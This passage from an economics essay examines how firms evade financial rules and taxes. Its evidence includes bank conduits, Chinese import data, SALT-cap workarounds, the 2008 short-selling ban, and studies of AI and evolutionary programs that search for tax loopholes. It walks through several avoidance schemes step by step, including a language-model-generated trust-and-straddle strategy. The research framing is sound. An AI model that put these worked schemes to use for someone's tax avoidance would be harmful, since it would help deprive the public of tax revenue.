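Capital requirements might also have cost banks little because shareholders already made them hold more capital than regulators required. Chen tested whether share prices reflected banks' liquidity guarantees, using a sample of 100 large American bank holding companies from 2001 to 2009. When more conduit paper matures overnight, investors can get out sooner, and the bank bears more of the loss on bad assets. Chen therefore checked whether banks with guarantees lost market value when the paper's maturities shortened and more borrowers fell behind on subprime mortgages.

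A typical shift towards overnight paper, combined with an average rise in missed mortgage payments, reduced a liquidity guarantor's market-to-book ratio by about 0.6 to 0.8% at an annual rate. Credit guarantees showed no such pattern, as expected if the bank bears those losses whatever the paper's maturity. Liquidity guarantors also had regulatory capital ratios 1.7 to 2.6 percentage points higher than other banks with conduits, or 1.2 to 2.2 points higher after Chen removed the direct effect of the exemption.

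Chen concludes that market discipline reduced the harm from regulatory arbitrage. But banks with conduits had much lower ratios than comparable banks without them. Together, and after allowing for the exemption, the two estimates still put liquidity guarantors about 0.9 to 1.7 points below banks that didn't use conduits, so shareholders may have narrowed the gap without closing it.

The market also responded more than ten times as strongly from 2006 to 2009 as from 2001 to 2005, when banks could most easily have changed course. Acharya and colleagues found no link between a bank's conduits and its monthly share returns from January to July 2007. Then, in the three days around 9 August, a bank whose conduit paper equalled its equity lost about 1.1% more of its share value than a bank with no conduits. Bondholders of large financial firms may have been even less watchful. Acharya, Anginer and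 Warburton found in *The End of Market Discipline* that before the Dodd–Frank reforms, the interest these firms paid depended less on their risk than it did for other firms, as would happen if investors expected a government rescue.

Market discipline therefore weakens the ten-for-one inference but doesn't overturn it. Some banks probably held capital to satisfy their shareholders, which would make the official minimum less costly for those banks. But shareholders are unlikely to have made the rule unnecessary, because most of their reaction came so late.

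### Inventing a route and copying it

The price of conduit paper measures what it costs a bank already using the loophole to use it a little more, but not what it costs to get started. Kisin and Manela include a fixed cost in their model but don't estimate it. Their group contained only 18 of more than 2,500 American bank holding companies, and those 18 were about 100 times larger than the average. A bank that could move only $200 million of loans would earn perhaps $200,000 a year from a conduit, and legal and rating fees might easily exceed that. Small banks also had more capital to spare, so fixed costs are probably not the whole reason they stayed out.

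A bank's start-up cost also differs from the cost of inventing the scheme. Somebody first had to write a definition of default that would satisfy regulators that investors bore the credit risk, and satisfy investors that the bank did. After that, other banks could copy it. The rating agency Moody's described the capital saving in a 2003 guide to conduits. Arteta and colleagues explain that a vehicle had no staff or offices, because law firms, investment managers and other service providers did all the work. A newcomer could hire people who had done it before. By January 2007, 127 sponsors were running 301 conduits.

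Suppose the original scheme cost $20 million to develop and each copy costs $1 million. A bank with a $1 billion conduit earning $1 million a year would take 20 years to recover the cost of developing the scheme, but only one year to recover the cost of copying it. If 127 sponsors use the scheme, the average cost is $1.15 million, only slightly more than the cost of a copy. A low price for using a loophole is therefore weak evidence that finding it was cheap, or that finding the next one will be. Nobody seems to have measured the actual cost of inventing the conduit guarantee.

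The two costs also need different patches. The 10% charge made each use of the conduit route more expensive, but not enough to stop banks using it. Abolishing the exemption removed the route's advantage, so a bank that wanted the same relief had to find another scheme and perhaps pay to develop it.

### Who bore the rest of the cost

The shadow cost includes only what a bank loses. A bank's failure would also hurt depositors, taxpayers and other banks, but the bank has little reason to count that harm when choosing between a conduit and its balance sheet.

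Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez calculate that the 30 largest sponsors would have needed $69 billion more capital if their conduits' assets had been on their balance sheets. At a 5% premium, avoiding that capital saved them about $3.4 billion a year. The $69 billion was 6.1% of the capital they had, but it was very unevenly spread. Sachsen Landesbank, a government-controlled German bank, would have needed 80% more capital. It couldn't honour its guarantees when the run began, and on 17 August 2007 it became the first bank to need a bailout.

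The damage spread well beyond the sponsors. Conduit paper shrank from $1.3 trillion in July 2007 to $833 billion in December. Most sponsors of the securities vehicles were European banks, but the vehicles' debts were mainly in dollars. As Arteta and colleagues describe, these banks suddenly had to borrow dollars abroad, where their own central banks could not immediately help, and this spread the shock across the financial system.

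The social cost of the evasion is the extra harm that arose because banks bought more mortgage assets, with less capital and shorter funding, than they otherwise would have. The sponsors' losses of $68 billion to $204 billion don't measure this, because many of the mortgages would have gone bad whoever held them. Estimating the social cost requires judging what banks would have done under a rule they couldn't avoid. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez concede that 8% capital would not have covered every possible conduit loss, but they think most banks would never have set up conduits if they had needed to hold that much capital.

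## Does a larger incentive bring more evasion?

More money at stake usually brings more evasion, but not necessarily in proportion. The increase depends on the costs of evading. Some of these are fixed, such as the legal fees for setting up a company, and others grow with use, such as the extra interest on conduit paper. A simple decision rule combines them. Let *t* be the levy and *c* the running cost of avoiding it, both as a share of the business moved. Let *x* be the business a firm could move and *F* the fixed cost of the scheme. The firm evades when

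(t − c) × x > F.

Under this rule, a single firm moves either none of its loans or all the loans it can. Suppose the scheme costs a fixed $300,000 a year plus 0.2% of the loans moved, and the firm could move $100 million of loans. At a levy of 0.4%, it would save $200,000 after running costs, which is less than the fixed cost, so it moves none. At 0.6%, it would save $400,000, so it moves all $100 million. Raising the levy further doesn't increase the amount moved, because the firm has no more loans to move.

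A whole market responds more smoothly than a single firm because its firms differ in size. The table applies the same costs to ten firms that could move $20 million, $40 million and so on up to $200 million, for a total of $1.1 billion.

| Levy | Break-even size | Business moved | Share of movable business |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | $300 million | $0 | 0% |
| 0.4% | $150 million | $540 million | 49% |
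| 0.6% | $75 million | $980 million | 89% |
| 1% | $37.5 million | $1,080 million | 98% |
| 2% | $16.7 million | $1,100 million | 100% |

As the levy increases, evasion starts at zero, rises steeply and then levels off. If the ten firms also had $900 million of loans that they couldn't move, they would never move more than 55% of the total, however high the levy. The elasticity is about 1.6 between levies of 0.4% and 0.6% but only about 0.02 between 1% and 2%, so an estimate from one part of the curve is a poor guide to another.

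Evasion would grow in proportion to the levy if there were no fixed cost and each loan cost more to move than the last, with the first $1 million costing 0.01% to move, the second 0.02% and so on. The firm would then move $50 million at a levy of 0.5% and $100 million at 1%.

Telling these shapes apart requires evidence from many levels of incentive. The elasticity of 2 to 2.5 for Swiss deposits came from a single new tax, so it fits any of the shapes.

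### Missing imports

Chinese import taxes come closer to the ideal, because they varied widely from product to product. Across the 1,663 products in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (Fisman and Wei, 2001), the combined tariff and value-added tax ranged from 13% to 104%, with an average of 36%. For each product, the paper compared the exports to China that Hong Kong recorded in 1998 with the imports from Hong Kong that China recorded. The two figures should match. If Hong Kong recorded $110 of a product and China only $100, about 10% was missing.

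The gap between the two records grew by about 3% for each extra percentage point of tax. The standard error was 0.74, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5% to 4.4%. The total amount of evasion can't be read from the average gap, which was slightly negative because China's records included some goods from elsewhere that had only passed through Hong Kong. Those goods paid the same tax whether or not they were recorded as coming from Hong Kong, so the errors shouldn't vary with the tax rate and probably don't distort the estimate of how evasion changed with it.

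Importers did much of the evasion by mislabelling goods. When Fisman and Wei allowed for the tax on similar products, the slope for a product's own tax roughly doubled to 6. A higher tax on similar products made the gap smaller, as expected if importers were relabelling goods to pay a lower rate. In 1996 the highest and lowest taxes within narrow categories of furniture differed by 20 percentage points on average, and the gap was 64% larger for the most heavily taxed types. After the government made the furniture rates uniform in 1997, the difference in gaps shrank to about 3%. The incentive to relabel depends on the difference between two rates, so a government can remove it without lowering the average tax.

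Fisman and Wei also estimated the slope separately for four bands of tax.

| Tax rate | Growth in the gap per extra point of tax | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Below 29% | −2.7% | 3.0 |
| 29% to 34% | 0.6% | 3.9 |
| 34% to 42% | 6.3% | 2.9 |
| 42% and above | 3.1% | 1.5 |

This looks like the curve for the ten firms, with little response at low rates, a steep rise and then a flatter stretch. Part of the punishment for evasion may have been fixed, so that cheating was worthwhile only above a certain tax rate. Or the chance of getting caught may have stayed the same as the tax rose, so that the gain from cheating outgrew the expected punishment even if no part of it was fixed. The flattening at the top may not be real, since the difference between the last two slopes is no larger than its margin of error.

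Many importers could lawfully avoid the tariff, since on average 80% of a product's imports were exempt. The estimated slope was close to zero for products whose imports were all exempt and about 17% per point for products with no exempt imports. The 17% figure is partly an extrapolation, because few products came near having no exemptions. The overall slope of 3% therefore averages over many importers who had little reason to cheat and some who had a strong one.

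In theory, higher taxes don't necessarily bring more evasion. Fisman and Wei cite a 1974 model by Shlomo Yitzhaki in which the fine depends on the tax evaded, so a higher rate raises the fine along with the gain, and evasion falls. Evidence from American tax audits was mixed. One study found elasticities between 0.5 and 3, while another found that higher rates reduced evasion. Both relied mainly on comparing people in different tax brackets, who also had different incomes. Comparing products taxed at different rates avoids that problem, but if a government set lower taxes on easily smuggled goods, the effect of taxes on evasion would look too small.

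### Lenders outside the rule

The British evidence on capital requirements covers a wide range of incentives too. The Financial Services Authority's minimum ratios ran from 8% to 23%, and Aiyar and colleagues recorded 132 changes in them. Because they fitted a straight line, their estimate that foreign branches replaced about a third of the lost lending is an average, and it can't show whether a three-point increase causes proportionally more leakage than a one-point increase. They found weak evidence that leakage was stronger when requirements rose than when they fell.

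Other regulated banks didn't noticeably lend more when a competitor's requirement went up. Aiyar and colleagues attribute this to cost. Regulated banks faced an average requirement of about 11%, while most of the branches' home countries required 8%, so the branches could lend more cheaply. In early results from a companion study, leakage was larger when one banking group owned both a regulated subsidiary and an unregulated branch. The decision rule predicts this, because a group that already has both can move a loan between them with little set-up cost.

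Banks with a small cushion of capital above their minimum cut lending less than banks with a large cushion, even though they should be under the most pressure. Aiyar and colleagues think banks with small cushions are those that can raise capital easily when they need it. A small cushion can therefore indicate either a strong incentive to evade or an easy way to comply.

Lending also moves between countries. Houston, Lin and Ma (2012), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, studied lending and investment in 120 countries by banks from 26 countries between 1996 and 2007. These foreign holdings grew 2.9% a year on average. Growth was about 1.05 percentage points faster where capital rules in the banks' home country were one standard deviation stricter, and about 0.77 points slower where rules in the receiving country were stricter by the same amount.

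Light regulation attracted banks much more strongly when the receiving country was rich, protected property and lenders' rights, and had good credit records. A bank gains little by escaping a capital rule if it can't recover its loans. Light regulation alone was a weak attraction, so Houston and colleagues are somewhat reassured about the risk of a race to the bottom.

These flows are less clearly evasion than the missing imports. Banks may go abroad for better business, and countries may change their rules in response to the money coming in. To address this, Houston and colleagues used characteristics such as latitude and ethnic diversity to predict how strict a country's rules would be, and got similar results. This method works only if those characteristics affect bank lending solely through regulation and the other factors in their model. That is hard to believe for latitude, which is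 also related to trade, climate and history.

### Why some banks left a loophole unused

The comparison is cleaner when many firms have access to the same loophole at the same time, as American banks did with trust-preferred securities. A bank's parent company set up a trust, which sold the securities to investors and lent the proceeds to the parent. The parent had to pay interest, but could postpone it for up to five years, and didn't have to repay the loan for 30 or 40 years. On 21 October 1996 the Federal Reserve agreed to count the securities towards Tier 1 capital, the highest-quality kind, as long as they made up no more than about a quarter of it. A company with $75 million of shareholders' money could borrow another $25 million through a trust and report $100 million of capital.

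The Federal Reserve had openly approved this, so it was legal. It still counts as evasion in the broad sense, because it let banks take on more debt without lowering their official capital ratios.

Boyson, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2015), in *Why Don't All Banks Practice Regulatory Arbitrage?*, followed 857 publicly traded bank holding companies, of which 518 issued trust-preferred securities. The issuers tended to have less spare capital and a lower franchise value. Franchise value is what a bank's business is worth beyond its recorded assets, for instance because of loyal depositors. A bank with a valuable franchise has more to lose by failing, so it has less use for extra debt. Weakly capitalised banks had also made more use of conduits, and every bank in the sample that sponsored conduits also used trust-preferred securities.

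Most of the 339 therefore probably had little incentive to get round the rule, because they already held more capital than it required. Counting them as cases of high incentive and low evasion would be a mistake, even though they faced the same rule and loophole as everyone else.

A bank whose Tier 1 ratio was 4.1 percentage points higher than another's held about 5.8 points less of its Tier 1 capital in these securities. When a bank's own ratio rose by 2 points, the share fell by only about 0.6 points. The change within a bank was therefore roughly a fifth of the difference between banks per point of capital ratio, although the two statistical models aren't strictly comparable. The within-bank figure is the better guide to the effect of a rule change, because a tighter rule raises the pressure on existing banks without giving them a new business model.

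Boyson and colleagues tested two other explanations. If banks used the loophole because they expected a government rescue, the pattern should have depended on the largest banks, but it was the same when those banks were excluded. If managers were gambling with shareholders' money, banks whose managers owned few shares should have used the loophole most, but banks whose managers owned more shares used it more.

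Fixed costs explain some of the remaining differences. Only 25 of the 857 companies used conduits, which were expensive to set up. Trust-preferred securities were cheaper, and they became cheaper still in 2000, when the investment bank Salomon Smith Barney began pooling small banks' issues and selling them together. Suppose a small issue saves a bank $150,000 a year. If pooling cuts the fees from $300,000 to $50,000, the bank recovers them in four months instead of two years. Small banks took up the pooled version quickly. The capital rule hadn't become any stricter, so the change came from lower costs.

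**Legal risk.** In December 2003 a new accounting rule cast doubt on whether the securities would still count as capital. Issuance fell by about 20% until the Federal Reserve settled the question in April 2005. The fall may have been modest because the contracts let banks repay investors early if the securities lost their status, which limited the banks' potential losses from issuing them. In China, the evasion gap grew with the tax even though importers had no such protection. They risked losing their goods and paying an unspecified fine, and China executed some importers and customs officials for evading tariffs.

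Franchise value partly reflects a bank's reputation, but the study doesn't test whether customers or regulators punished banks for using the loophole. The evidence supports the narrower claim that banks with a valuable business to protect wanted less debt.

### Mortgages and non-bank lenders

Lenders that take no deposits, often called shadow banks, face fewer rules than banks. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018) found in *Fintech, regulatory arbitrage, and the rise of shadow banks* that these lenders' share of new American home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. They compared places where banks were more and less exposed to four new burdens: higher capital requirements, stricter treatment of the rights to collect mortgage payments, lawsuits over past lending, and a change of supervisor for some lenders. Banks shrank most where the burdens were heaviest, and shadow banks partly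 filled the gap. Regulation isn't the only reason business moves outside a rule, however.

These comparisons are good evidence that regulation mattered, but they don't show how much of the national growth it caused. Using a model of the mortgage market, Buchak and colleagues attributed about 60% of shadow banks' growth to regulation and 30% to technology. In another 2017 draft, they put the shares at 55% and 35%. Their slides also show that the largest shadow banks had disappeared just after the financial crisis, so part of the growth was a recovery.

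Technology itself attracted customers. Online lenders charged 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points more than others, or about $300 a year on a $200,000 loan, apparently because borrowers valued the convenience. In later work, Buchak and colleagues found that lending responded much more to disruptions in the market where lenders sell their loans, such as central-bank bond buying, than to changes in capital requirements.

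### Private credit

The same argument now concerns private credit, which a Hoover Institution essay defines broadly as loans that non-bank lenders make and keep. Much of it goes to mid-sized companies. White & Case's *Migration of corporate lending from banks to private credit* gives the usual explanation that higher capital requirements and regulators' 2013 guidance on loans to heavily indebted companies pushed this lending out of banks.

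Private credit funds have far more capital than banks, the opposite of what we would expect if they had grown because they could operate with less. In a February 2026 draft of *Bank Capital and the Growth of Private Credit*, Chernenko, Ialenti and Scharfstein (2024) applied the rules for banks to American private credit funds and found a median capital ratio of 36%. A December 2025 draft by Chernenko and colleagues gave 48% for the type of publicly reporting fund structured most like other private credit funds.

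In a simplified example, a fund makes $100 of company loans with $36 from investors and $64 borrowed from a bank. The bank loses money only if the company loans lose more than 36% of their value. If the bank needs 8% capital against its loan to the fund, it holds about $5, so there is about $41 in total to absorb losses on the company loans. A bank that made the same loans itself would need only $8 of capital.

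This is strong evidence against the idea that private credit is mainly a way to hold less capital against loans, but it doesn't rule out regulation as a cause. Chernenko and colleagues argue that banks find lending to the funds more attractive than lending to the companies, and that some banks make company loans through affiliated funds to avoid having supervisors oversee a risky loan portfolio. That would still be regulatory arbitrage, but changing the minimum capital ratio might do little to reverse it.

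Another possibility is that private credit mostly adds to bank lending. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Examining the Relationship Between Bank Lending and Private Credit* (2025) tested whether the funds were replacing banks. According to *New study finds private credit complements bank lending*, a summary from the funds' trade association, MFA, companies that borrowed from private credit funds were also more likely to borrow from banks. This is only limited evidence against replacement, because a growing company may borrow more from both, and a bank can keep a company's safer loans while a fund takes over the riskier ones.

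The growth of private credit is therefore a poor measure of how strongly lenders respond to capital rules, since the market's total size also reflects every other cause of that growth. The mortgage study at least compared places with different regulatory burdens.

### How much, or how soon?

Nearly all of these findings concern how much activity moves rather than how fast. The decision rule doesn't include time either, so under it a firm that would gain $1 and a firm that would gain $1 million should both evade at once. Linking incentives to speed requires a further assumption, such as that firms with more to gain search harder.

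The best direct evidence on speed comes from trust-preferred securities. Boyson and colleagues estimated how long each bank took to first issue them. Banks with little spare capital and a low franchise value tended to issue sooner, much the same pattern as for the amounts issued. They mention this result without publishing the figures, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The dates they give are more informative about the market as a whole. Ordinary companies had sold similar securities since 1993, and banks had almost $20 billion outstanding by the end of 1996, ten weeks after the Federal Reserve's decision. But fewer than 10% of banks had any outstanding then, and the share reached about 80% only at the end of 2005. Mergers account for some of that rise, because the banks that disappeared were less likely to have issued them.

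The other studies contain only weak evidence about timing. In Britain, regulated banks made roughly half to two-thirds of their lending cuts in the same quarter that their requirements rose. For the foreign branches, Aiyar and colleagues report only a total over four quarters, a period they chose in advance, so the leakage could have come early or late in that period. Houston and colleagues had three surveys of bank rules to cover twelve years and applied each one to a four-year period, so precise dating is impossible.

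China cut many tariffs in October 1997. Fisman and Wei compared 1997 with 1998 and found that the gap shrank by about 1.7% for each percentage point of tax removed, compared with 3% per point when they compared products. Importers may have needed more than a year to adjust fully, but the estimate is too imprecise to tell. Some may also have held back goods until the lower rates took effect.

A stronger incentive may therefore lead firms to adopt a scheme sooner, but only if the scheme is already profitable for them. Many small banks, however short of capital, had to wait until 2000, when pooling made issuing the securities affordable.

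## Can loopholes be predicted before they are used?

Forecasters have had some success predicting which loophole firms will use, much less predicting when they will use it, and very little predicting how much business will go through it. Suppose an official had forecast, before the 1% levy on loans, that lenders would turn a fifth of their loans into van contracts within two years. To close the loophole in advance, the official would need to know only that lenders would use van contracts. Estimating how long the levy would work requires knowing when they would switch, and estimating how much money it would raise requires knowing how many loans they would convert.

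### A forecast from December 2017

On 7 December 2017, while Congress was considering a large tax bill, thirteen American tax experts published *The Games They Will Play* (Avi-Yonah, Batchelder and colleagues, 2017), a list of ways taxpayers would game it. The list drew on many other people's work in what Shaviro (2017), one of the thirteen, called "the rushed public conversation". The final law capped the federal deduction for state and local taxes at $10,000. *The Games They Will Play Update* (Miller, Shanske and colleagues) had a section on how states could restructure their taxes to keep them deductible.

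States did exactly that. *Too Much SALT* (2023) describes the method that lasted, which uses businesses such as partnerships, whose profits normally count as their owners' income. Suppose a partner's share of the profit is $1 million and the state income tax is 5%, or $50,000. The partner can deduct only $10,000 of that tax if she pays it herself, but if the partnership pays it, the whole $50,000 is deductible as a business expense. The state then gives the partner a $50,000 credit so that the tax isn't paid twice. The extra $40,000 deduction saves the partner $14,800 at the top federal rate of 37%, and the state collects as much as before.

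So the experts were right about the general route. But states tried several schemes of this kind, and according to the Tax Policy Center's *State Pass-Through Entity Taxes Let Some Residents Avoid the SALT Cap*, the Treasury disallowed others but not this one. Predicting which scheme would last therefore meant predicting the Treasury's decisions as well as the states' ideas.

The timing also depended on the Treasury. States began looking for workarounds as soon as the cap became law, but the tax authority didn't signal its approval until 9 November 2020, nearly three years later. Fourteen states had adopted the method by June 2021 and more than 30 by January 2024, according to the Tax Policy Center's *How do state pass-through entity taxes work?* (2024). The amounts became clear even later. In Maryland alone, taxpayers claimed $657 million of these credits in 2023, and the think tank ITEP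 found that 84% went to people with incomes above $500,000. Someone who knew in 2017 that states would restructure their taxes could not have worked out from that when it would happen or how much taxpayers would claim.

Similarly, European officials probably knew in advance of at least two of the three main routes around the Savings Directive, but not how much money would move through them. Sweden's Finance Ministry did forecast how much its bond tax would raise, but the tax raised only about a thirtieth of that.

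### Six recurring routes

Most of the financial cases fit a short list of routes.

| Route | Examples |
|---|---|
| Relabel | Swaps that became futures; goods that Chinese importers declared as lower-taxed products; bank debt that counted as capital |
| Relocate | Swedish shares traded in London; loans from foreign banks' British branches |
| Change the owner | Swiss accounts in the names of Panamanian companies; stablecoin rewards paid by exchanges instead of issuers |
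| Change the date | Goods that importers may have held back until China cut its tariffs |
| Stay under a threshold | Banks just below $10 billion of assets; firms dealing in less than $8 billion of swaps |
| Split the transaction | A bank guarantee plus a bill sold to an investor, in place of a bank loan |

The categories overlap somewhat. A commercial paper conduit belongs in three rows, because it gave the loans a new owner, relabelled a credit guarantee as a liquidity guarantee and split off the expected loss into separate notes. The good fit between the list and these cases isn't evidence that the list is right, because the list was drawn from them. If almost any scheme fits somewhere, new schemes can't show that the list is wrong either.

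A fairer test is to apply an old list to schemes its author didn't use to write it. In 1985 the economist Joseph Stiglitz divided tax avoidance into three types: shifting income to a taxpayer with a lower rate, turning it into a kind of income with a lower rate, and postponing the tax. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) applied these types to 36 known American tax strategies. Ten postponed tax and five shifted income between taxpayers. The other 21 fitted none of the types, so the paper added a fourth, "legal cleverness", for strategies that use the wording of the law to escape tax entirely.

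The old list therefore covered 15 of the 36, or 42%. The test is a little unfair to Stiglitz, because the sample left out schemes that depend on disputed valuations and kept those that depend on legal texts, where clever wording matters most. Still, the fourth type is so broad that an official would learn little from it about what to look for.

The routes are more useful as a checklist for a particular rule. The Savings Directive taxed a payment if it was interest, came from a bank in a participating place, and went to an individual. Each condition points to a route that investors later took, so an official could have written the routes down in 2003 and checked them against the record five years later.

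*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) sets out strategies that firms might use to get round the European Union's AI Act. The name comes from computer security, where a red team attacks its own side's system to find weaknesses. The paper also cites earlier work on how developers could game one of the Act's thresholds, which is based on the computing power used to train a model. Such a list will be good evidence about prediction only if somebody later counts the strategies that firms ignored as well as those they used.

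### The short-selling ban of 2008

One obvious way round a ban on short selling went largely unused during the 2008 financial crisis. A short seller borrows a share they expect to fall, sells it for, say, $30, then buys it back at $25 and returns it, making $5. Shortly after midnight on 19 September 2008, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, banned short selling of 797 financial stocks. The list soon grew to about 1,000, and the ban lasted until 8 October.

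Options offered a substitute for short selling. A put is the right to sell a share at a fixed price, and a call is the right to buy one. An investor who buys a put and sells a call, both at $30, gains $5 if the share falls to $25 and loses $5 if it rises to $35, just like a short seller who sold at $30. Options on hundreds of the banned stocks already traded on exchanges every day. If how fast investors get round a rule depends mainly on whether a substitute exists, they should have switched to options within days.

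Short sellers mostly didn't move into options during the ban. Grundy, Lim and Verwijmeren (2012), in *Do option markets undo restrictions on short sales?*, found that option trading in banned stocks fell significantly relative to other stocks, and concluded that the ban had effectively restricted options too. Battalio and Schultz (2009), in *Regulatory Uncertainty and Market Liquidity*, matched 330 banned stocks with others of similar price and size. Option trading stayed at about 15% of share trading in both groups, and records of newly opened positions at two exchanges showed little sign of a move into options. Both results can hold if trading in the banned shares also fell. Short selling in large banned stocks dropped by about 77%, according to Boehmer, Jones and Zhang (2009), in *Shackling Short Sellers*.

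The explanation is that buying puts as a substitute depended on short selling, which the SEC had banned. A dealer who sells an investor a put loses money if the share falls, and normally protects itself by selling the share short. At first the SEC let option dealers sell short for this purpose only until the end of 19 September, and several threatened to stop trading. Early on Monday the 22nd the SEC extended the exemption, but a dealer could not use it for a trade that it knew would increase a customer's net bet against a stock covered by the ban. Some large investors, including the Californian pension fund CalPERS, had also stopped lending their shares.

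All this made options expensive to trade. On a typical day in August, the gap between the buying and selling price of a put was about 5% of its value. On the afternoon of 19 September, it was about 20% for stocks covered by the ban. If the put and the call are each worth $2, opening and later closing both positions costs 20 cents with a 5% gap. With a 20% gap it costs 80 cents, or 2.7% of the price of a $30 share. The gaps narrowed after the first few days, but Battalio and Schultz estimate that option traders paid an extra $505 million over the whole ban.

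They offer both the SEC's condition and the higher cost as explanations but can't say which mattered more. The condition may have been weak, since it gave dealers a reason not to ask what their customers were doing. The ban's length probably mattered too. The SEC had said it would last 10 to 30 days, so investors had little time to benefit from a new arrangement.

However, Battalio and Schultz cite a study by Harris, Namvar and Phillips in which the 2008 short-selling ban pushed up share prices mainly for companies without listed options, as would happen if investors had used options to bet against the others. *Equity Options During the Shorting Ban of 2008* finds that the ban probably affected the options market less than people first thought. A substantial amount of trading in stocks covered by the ban that were also listed in Canada moved there, although total trading doesn't show how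 much of it was short selling. Investors may therefore have got round the ban more by trading in Canada than by switching to options.

A forecaster could have checked in advance whether the substitute depended on the restricted activity. ICE's customers could hold futures without anyone needing a swap, whereas option dealers needed to sell short. This difference explains the two cases well, but I noticed it only after seeing their outcomes, so it would need testing on rules whose outcomes are still unknown.

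### Searching for loopholes by machine

Several researchers have tried to automate the search for loopholes. In *Detecting tax evasion*, Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues (2016) built a program that evolves tax schemes and audit checklists against each other. They were responding to cases like one in which auditors who had learned to detect a tax shelter called BOSS missed a variant that became known as Son of BOSS.

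They tested the program on a known scheme called iBOB. In their example, Mr Jones's share of a hotel is worth $198, and its recorded cost for tax purposes is $119, so a sale would create a taxable gain of $79. Before the sale, a family trust that he controls buys the share from one of his partnerships with a $198 promissory note, which it never intends to pay. This raises the recorded cost to $198, so the sale creates no taxable gain.

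The program starts with 100 random sequences of transactions and 100 checklists. Each sequence scores L × (1 − s), where L is the tax loss it produces and s is how suspicious it looks under a checklist. The checklists get the negative of that score. The program then copies the best sequences and checklists with random changes, and repeats this for 100 generations. It found iBOB in 34 of 100 runs when no checklist could detect the scheme, but iBOB didn't spread when the checklists could detect it.

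This was a rediscovery in a very small simulation. Hemberg and colleagues had supplied the hotel, the trust and the promissory note, so the search only had to combine them. *Discovering and Detecting Tax Avoidance Using Natural Language Processing and Coevolutionary Algorithms* (Bhattacharya, 2025) gave the two roles to language models. The planning model consistently found iBOB, as well as variants more effective than those already known. Finding new variants is closer to prediction, although these belonged to a family of schemes that auditors already knew.

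Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, looked for loopholes by comparing business plans that differed in form but not in substance. They translated a selection of company and tax laws into code and had a program generate many ways for a multinational to set up subsidiaries and license a patent between them. They compared only plans that earned the same revenue in the same four countries. Profits after tax would be almost equal if the tax system treated equivalent plans alike, but the ranked profits fell in sharp steps, which suggested loopholes.

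Plans in the most profitable group used each of two Dutch provisions about 2.9 times on average, compared with 0.6 times or less in the other groups. A second program extracted the typical structure, in which an Irish company managed from Bermuda licensed the patent to a Dutch company, which licensed it to the other companies. This is the core of the Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich, which real companies used from roughly 2000 to 2020. Again, the researchers had chosen laws that made a famous scheme possible. They say the main obstacle to wider use is translating laws into code, and the language models they tried did not do this well enough.

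*LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025) simulates lawsuits in which each side chooses from 13 actions, such as requesting documents or offering to settle. An agent trained by reinforcement learning won 74% of the time, counting a settlement as half a win. An agent that chose a general tactic and left the details to the language model GPT-4o won 57%, GPT-4o alone 43% and a set of handwritten rules 25%. In some simulated lawsuits, one side exploited loopholes in court procedure to wear the other down without breaking the rules, for example by mixing repeated document requests with settlement offers.

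That result is less surprising than it sounds, because the training reward included points for increasing the opponent's burden. The published averages don't support Badhe's claim that stricter sanctions reduced such tactics. The exploitation score was 24.6 with the mildest sanctions and 25.7 with the harshest. The simulation used no real court data.

All four projects search for ways round rules. None estimates how many real taxpayers or litigants would use them, or predicts when, since a generation in a simulation doesn't correspond to any number of months.

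### Language models and tax strategies

Blair-Stanek and colleagues tested language models on the text of the law, without translating it into code. They used 36 tax strategies, mostly from the American tax authority's public list of abusive transactions. Each took an expert at least nine hours to reconstruct, because the public descriptions leave out the details a taxpayer would need. They also wrote a broken version of each strategy, with one step changed so that it could not work.

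| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Recognise a working strategy as viable | o3 35 of 36; Claude Sonnet 4 35; Gemini 2.5 Pro 34 |
| Wrongly call a broken strategy viable | o3 12 of 36; Claude Sonnet 4 20; Gemini 2.5 Pro 14 |
| Fill in one missing step | Top grade on slightly over half of 144 steps, at best |
| Write a whole strategy | o1-preview 11 of 36 worked; Claude 3.5 Sonnet 7 |

"Viable" here means roughly that a taxpayer who disclosed the strategy might avoid penalties, even if a court would reject it. The three models in the first two rows never answered yes when asked whether a broken strategy was correct. That perfect score means little because the researchers had rewritten the broken steps until the models gave the right answer.

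Checking strategies is the harder part of using these models. If o3 screened 36 new strategies, of which 11 worked, then at the rates in the table it would pass about 11 good ones and 8 bad ones, and an expert would still have to separate the two. When the models graded complete strategies written by other models, their grades agreed only weakly to moderately with the expert's.

In the last task, the models received the relevant laws, the taxpayer's situation and the goal, but none of the steps. This made the search much easier than starting with the whole tax code. Still, one of o1-preview's 11 working strategies appears to be new. It uses a common trust fund, which pools several parties' money, and a straddle, a pair of investments in which one gains whatever the other loses.

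Suppose a taxpayer owns 90% of the fund, and one half of the straddle loses $1 million while the other gains $1 million. The fund sells the losing half, and the taxpayer reports a $900,000 loss. The other parties then put in enough money to reduce the taxpayer's share to 10%. Later in the same tax year the fund sells the winning half, and the taxpayer reports only $100,000 of the gain. The taxpayer has a net tax loss of $800,000. Because both sales fall in the same tax year, the strategy avoids the restrictions that Congress placed on straddles. The strategy combines two of the listed routes, a split transaction and a change of owner.

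The researchers searched court decisions and official documents and found no earlier example of the strategy, but tax advisers keep their plans secret, so nobody can be certain it was new. Their expert gave it the top grade based on the laws in the prompt. In a later article, *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* by Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), they called the strategy "a wake-up call" but judged that it would probably lose in court. Perhaps few taxpayers would use it, then.

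These models date from mid-2024 to mid-2025 and are several generations old by December 2026, so their scores are best read as a minimum for current models. Models had already improved rapidly at tax law. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) reports that GPT-3 made clear errors when applying tax statutes, and that later models are accurate enough for people to discuss deploying them, although their reasoning still has gaps.

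### Who searches first

Rule-makers could use these tools before a rule takes effect. Fratrič and colleagues suggest that, with enough computing power, anyone could evaluate every new law in public. Liu and colleagues' models rediscovered historical loopholes in simulated rule systems. They propose stress-testing bills before they are enacted and having human experts check each suggested loophole. Badhe would make such tests compulsory for court procedures. *Legal Zero-Days* (2025) points out that law has no equivalent of the automated tests that programmers run on software.

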